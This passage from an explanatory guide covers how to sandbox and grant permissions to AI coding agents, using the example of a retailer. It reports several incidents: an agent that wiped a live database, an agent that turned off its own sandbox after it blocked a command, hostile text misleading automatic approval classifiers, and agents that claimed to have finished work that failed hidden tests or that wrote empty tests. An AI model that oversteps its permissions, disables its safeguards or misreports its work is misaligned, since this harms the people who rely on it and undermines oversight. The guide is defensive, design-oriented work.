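4. The agent edits and runs code in the same container.

Codex can keep the prepared container for up to 12 hours and reuse it for later tasks. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes similar setup scripts, network levels and caching for Claude Code's cloud sessions.

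A malicious package that runs only when the agent's code imports it has no access to setup secrets or the internet. Ordinary environment variables, however, stay available to the agent for the whole task. The setup phase has much less protection, because an install script that runs then can access both the internet and the secrets. The setup script should therefore install from a lockfile and a mirror, with install scripts disabled, and its only secret should be a key limited to downloading packages.

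The model can still choose which packages are installed, even when the phases are separate. Setup runs after Codex has copied the branch, and an agent may have written that branch's dependency list in an earlier task. Setup then installs those packages with full internet access, although the agent never had any. Someone should review changes to a dependency list before a setup script uses it.

Codex users can also give the agent internet access while it works. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset called "Common dependencies", which permits PyPI, npm, GitHub and dozens of other sites, and an option that allows only read-only requests. The preset limits only which servers the agent can contact, so the agent can still install any package on PyPI, including one that a stranger registered yesterday under an invented name.

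The retailer's analyst agent needs none of this during a task, because pandas and matplotlib cover nearly all its work. The retailer can build one environment each week:

1. An employee lists the packages that the agent needs directly.
2. An installer works out the complete set and ignores releases less than a week old.
3. The employee looks at any new names, and a scanner compares the versions with a database of known vulnerabilities.
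4. The build program installs the set from the mirror, checks every hash and accepts only prebuilt packages.
5. It draws a few test charts and saves the environment as a read-only image.

If the model's code tries to import a missing package, the program can return an error message: "`plotly` is not installed, and this sandbox cannot install packages. Use matplotlib for charts." The model can usually rewrite the chart with matplotlib. If it can't, it can request the package by name, and the request stays pending until the employee who maintains the list reviews it.

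## When an output needs wider rights

A request for a missing package can wait until an employee has time for it, but other requests for wider rights come up in the middle of a task. The retailer may want an agent to correct orders in the live database, run a command that the sandbox blocks, or write code for the public website. The agent can't do these tasks within its existing limits, so somebody has to grant an exception. The remaining protection depends on who grants the exception, what they know when they decide, and how long it lasts.

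### A live database mistaken for a test database

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and says the developer had given the agent production access so it could repair the table structure.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that changes a database's table structure by running files of SQL commands, called migrations, in order. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma need a disposable "shadow database" in which to replay all the earlier ones. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

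*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) lists user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries among the losses. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations, so two newer tables disappeared. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These details come from the developer's own post, but the cause is plausible because Prisma's manual warns against using one address for both databases.

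The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a table structure. Someone who saw it in an approval prompt could easily have thought it was harmless.

Madden writes for the company that makes Prisma, and he blames database tools more than agents. The tools' warnings often name the option that switches them off, and an agent trying to finish a task will use it. Prisma 8 has neither a shadow database nor a command that resets everything. It also records the version of each database's table structure and blocks migrations on a database with the wrong version. Madden says this catches a wrong database address, but it can do so only if the two databases have different versions, and a test database often has the same version as production.

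He also concedes that no tool can stop a process with the production password from connecting directly. The agent should therefore have only the test database's address and password, and the network rules should block the production server. The PocketOS agent also caused its damage with production access that its task didn't require.

### Writing to the database in five steps

Suppose a warehouse import gave 1,240 orders the region `NE` instead of `NW`, and the analyst asks the agent to correct them. Another 310,000 orders really do belong to `NE`, so a statement that omits the import number would change far too many. The retailer can handle the request as follows:

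1. The agent gets a login for a database branch, which is a copy that shares the original's storage and saves only the changes. It writes and tests its statement there.
2. A program runs the finished statement on a fresh branch. It records how many rows changed, their order numbers, and a few old and new values.
3. An employee who knows the orders sees this preview, along with the name of the database that will change, and approves or rejects it.
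4. A separate program, which has the production login, runs exactly the approved statement in a transaction.
5. If more rows change than the employee approved, the program rolls the transaction back. Otherwise it commits. The approval expires either way.

The employee therefore grants the right after seeing the affected rows, and the right lasts for one transaction. In SQL, the fourth step starts like this:

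```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET region = 'NW'
  WHERE import_id = 417 AND region = 'NE';
```

When the program runs the model's `UPDATE` in a transaction, PostgreSQL returns the number of rows changed, as in `UPDATE 1240`, and the program checks that count before sending `COMMIT` or `ROLLBACK`. The model's text must contain only one statement, because a second could be a `COMMIT` that runs before the check.

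The row count doesn't show which rows changed, so the program should also compare the order numbers with those in the preview. The count leaves out rows that PostgreSQL deletes in other tables because they depend on a deleted row. `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` return no row count, so the program should refuse them. A rollback can't recall an email that another system has already sent in response to the change.

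Prisma 8 can reject a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` that has no `WHERE` clause, but that wouldn't catch the faulty statement here, which would still have a condition on the region. Prisma's new way of approving destructive changes to the table structure is more useful because it allows only the operations listed in the current plan, whereas the older options allowed any data loss.

A database branch contains real customer data, so it needs the same read limits as production. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would copy the production database, try a migration on the copy and report the result. It could then back up the real database and run the migration there. The agent would hold only a token for this service.

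For corrections that come up every week, a programmer can write a narrow stored function instead:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION fix_region(batch int, new_region text)
RETURNS bigint LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
DECLARE n bigint;
BEGIN
  UPDATE orders SET region = new_region
    WHERE import_id = batch;
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n > 2000 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'would change % orders', n;
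  END IF;
  RETURN n;
END $$;
```

The exception undoes the update. The function runs with its owner's rights, so the agent's role needs no `UPDATE` right on the table, and only that role should be able to execute the function. The programmer grants the right to make these updates in advance, and it lasts as long as the role may call the function. The limit of 2,000 rows applies to each call, so an agent that can make many calls also needs a daily limit on total rows.

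The table shows what each safeguard does on its own.

| Safeguard | Live database used as a test database | Statement omits the import number | Right number of rows, but the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on a branch | allows if the agent also has the production login | reveals the mistake if somebody checks the count | reveals the mistake if somebody checks the rows |
| Preview and approval | allows if the tool deletes the data itself | stops if the employee notices the count | stops if the employee notices the rows |
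| Row-count limit | allows | stops | allows |
| Narrow function | stops if the agent can't write in any other way | stops | allows if the model supplies the wrong import |
| Separate production login | stops | allows once the statement reaches the program with that login | allows |

### Anthropic's three figures on approval

A shell command is harder to preview than an `UPDATE`, because no general method can list its effects in advance. Coding agents therefore mostly rely on the user or another model to approve commands. Anthropic has published three figures that people often quote together, although they measure different things.

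| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What the figure doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve about 93% of prompts | answers to permission prompts in Claude Code | how many approvals were mistakes |
| A sandbox leads to 84% fewer prompts | prompts in Anthropic's internal use | how much harm the sandbox prevented |
| Automatic mode catches about 83% of overeager actions | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | the rate for other users, or for actions nobody noticed |

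A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of plans when Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a command. This suggests that people do read some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The 83% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that the automatic check missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The collection consists of actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

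### What people notice in approval prompts

A person can know things that no program has recorded. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", only the user knows whether that includes the branches on the shared server. An employee at a retailer may remember that a server called `test-2` has been running the checkout since spring.

People often fail to use this knowledge when they answer approval prompts. In Anthropic's largest test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic sells the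 product it was testing. Both facts could have skewed the results, but only a very large correction would make 13.6% a good refusal rate.

People did better in a smaller study with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third began by setting standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

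The standing rules protected people least. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group ran, 20 percentage points more than with separate approval and 14.5 points more than with the model's review. The 35 people in the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Even 40% is high, but it's much lower than the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language. Coding agents show many more prompts, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of them show only a raw command on one line.

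Users often can't tell from a command alone whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do to files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever the script contains. A prompt can also mislead users when a file name points to a different location.

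*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The retailer should request approval only for a few irreversible actions and describe their effects, for example "Deletes 3 folders on the production server".

How long an approval lasts matters as much as its wording. Many coding agents offer a "don't ask again" button, and clicking it for one Python command may allow every later Python program to run. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try the same thing with another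 command.

### Automatic approval

An automatic classifier, here a language model that decides whether each action may run, doesn't get tired. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the results of tool calls, which are where hostile text usually arrives.
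3. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, a person takes over. If nobody is there, the session ends.

The second pass reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

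*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. A second agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The main agent finds a safer way in four of those seven cases, which leaves three for a person to handle.

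In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of overeager actions. This is close to Anthropic's 83%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases, so the two figures can't be used to rank the products. Trębacz and colleagues also say that their system doesn't guarantee security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that hostile text could mislead automatic approval in both companies' coding agents.

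Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in automatic mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

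The evidence suggests that a classifier is better than a person who answers dozens of prompts a day, but it doesn't show that one is better than a careful expert who reviews three changes a week.

### A boundary nobody can lift during a session

A person or a classifier can wrongly grant an exception, especially when the harmful request comes from the user, as in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise. A fixed boundary doesn't depend on case-by-case judgement. Anthropic says the first version of Claude Cowork, which ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, had "no component with the authority to grant an exception".

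A fixed boundary also blocks legitimate actions nobody foresaw. The agent then has to stop and explain what it needs, and an administrator can change the rules before the next session. This suits the retailer's analyst agent, which does similar work every day, but it would be more frustrating for a programmer whose tools need a new server every week.

Many products are somewhere in between. The table shows who can widen the agent's rights in each arrangement.

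| Arrangement | Who decides | What they know | How long the exception lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each command | the user | usually just the command | one command |
| "Don't ask again" | the user | the command that caused the prompt | until somebody removes the rule |
| Automatic approval | a model | the request and the proposed action | one action |
| Rule for a named command | an administrator | the expected use of the command | until the administrator changes it |
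| Fixed boundary | nobody during the session | – | no exceptions |

OpenAI notes in its Codex documentation that a rule permitting a named command is often better than widening the whole sandbox. The rule still has to be narrow, because one that permits every Python command permits almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such broad rules for this reason.

If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may by default ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Administrators can remove this option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` in settings that developers can't override. For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company uses requirements for its own staff so that Codex always works inside a sandbox.

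Companies can store Codex requirements in OpenAI's cloud or in a system file on each computer. If Codex can't download the cloud requirements and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them, which is another case of failing open. A company that depends on these requirements should put the essential ones in the system file.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security saw an agent turn off its sandbox after the sandbox had blocked a command. An agent must therefore not be able to grant itself exceptions. It may ask for one, but it shouldn't be able to change the sandbox setting, answer the approval prompt or edit the record of approvals. The program that shows the prompt should also write its own description of the action instead of relying on the agent's.

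A reviewing model only partly meets this condition. The main agent can't overrule it, but text that the main agent writes or passes on can still influence it. The retailer can let such a model decide on routine commands and require a named employee's approval for anything that changes a production system.

### Merged code runs with the product's rights

Some generated code is meant to run outside the sandbox eventually. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a page where customers can request refunds. In the sandbox, the code has no access to real orders or to the payment provider. Once somebody merges the code into the product's main version and deploys it, it runs without the sandbox's limits, using the website's database role and payment key.

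The person who merges the code grants these rights, usually after looking at the changed lines and the test results. The rights last until somebody replaces the code, which may not happen for years.

If the new page doesn't check who placed an order, one customer could request a refund on another's order. The code could have this flaw without attacking the sandbox or doing anything unusual while the agent was writing it. Automatic approval also lets edits to project files through without review, on the assumption that somebody will read them later. Anthropic says that company developers who use automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, so reviewers may have more to read.

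### What tests, static analysis and review can catch

Tests run the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Static analysis searches the source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. In a review, a person reads the change. Each method is good at finding different mistakes.

| Mistake in the refund page | Tests | Static analysis | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
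| The page crashes when an order is empty | find it if a test includes an empty order | sometimes finds it | may find it |
| The code pastes an order number into SQL | usually miss it | often finds it | finds it if the reviewer reads that line carefully |
| Any customer can request a refund on any order | find it if a test uses two customers | usually misses it | finds it if the reviewer thinks about who may use the page |

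Static analysis has trouble catching the last mistake because the code is missing a condition specific to the retailer's business, rather than using a forbidden function.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and could read the tool calls of two, Claude Code and Codex. In all 288 steps by these two, the agent ran the test suite before its final message. Depending on the experimental condition, Claude Code's finished code passed between 95% and 98.5% of hidden tests, which the agent couldn't see. But the study also confirmed a few cases where an agent claimed to have finished although its code passed no hidden tests. In one case, OpenCode reported that its own test had passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests.

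An agent that writes both the code and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both, or write tests that don't really check the code. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a numerical computing framework, judges found at least one such empty test in 25.5% of runs with Qwen3 and 17.9% with Gemini 3.1, but almost none with three versions of Codex. The judges often disagreed, so the large difference between models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

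The retailer should therefore have a person write the tests for important rules, such as who may refund an order, and store them where the agent can't change them. Blocking changes to every test file would be impractical. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests.

Human review may be getting lighter. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that developers merged changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. The AI co-written changes may have been simpler or better, or reviewers may have looked less closely.

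None of these studies measured how many security flaws the generated code contained. The refund page could pass every test of its normal behaviour and still accept the wrong customer, so a 97% pass rate on hidden tests doesn't mean 3% of the code is insecure. The results also can't show how many flaws static analysis or review would have removed. To get a rate for its own product, a retailer has to count the flaws each method finds and those found after release.

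The product also needs least privilege. The refund page can call a narrow database function that checks the logged-in customer, and the payment key can have a daily refund limit. A separate deployment program should hold the production credentials and accept only changes that somebody other than the agent has approved. It can release a new page to 1% of customers first and go back to the old version if refunds rise unexpectedly. Going back stops further losses, but the retailer still has to recover any refunds already paid.
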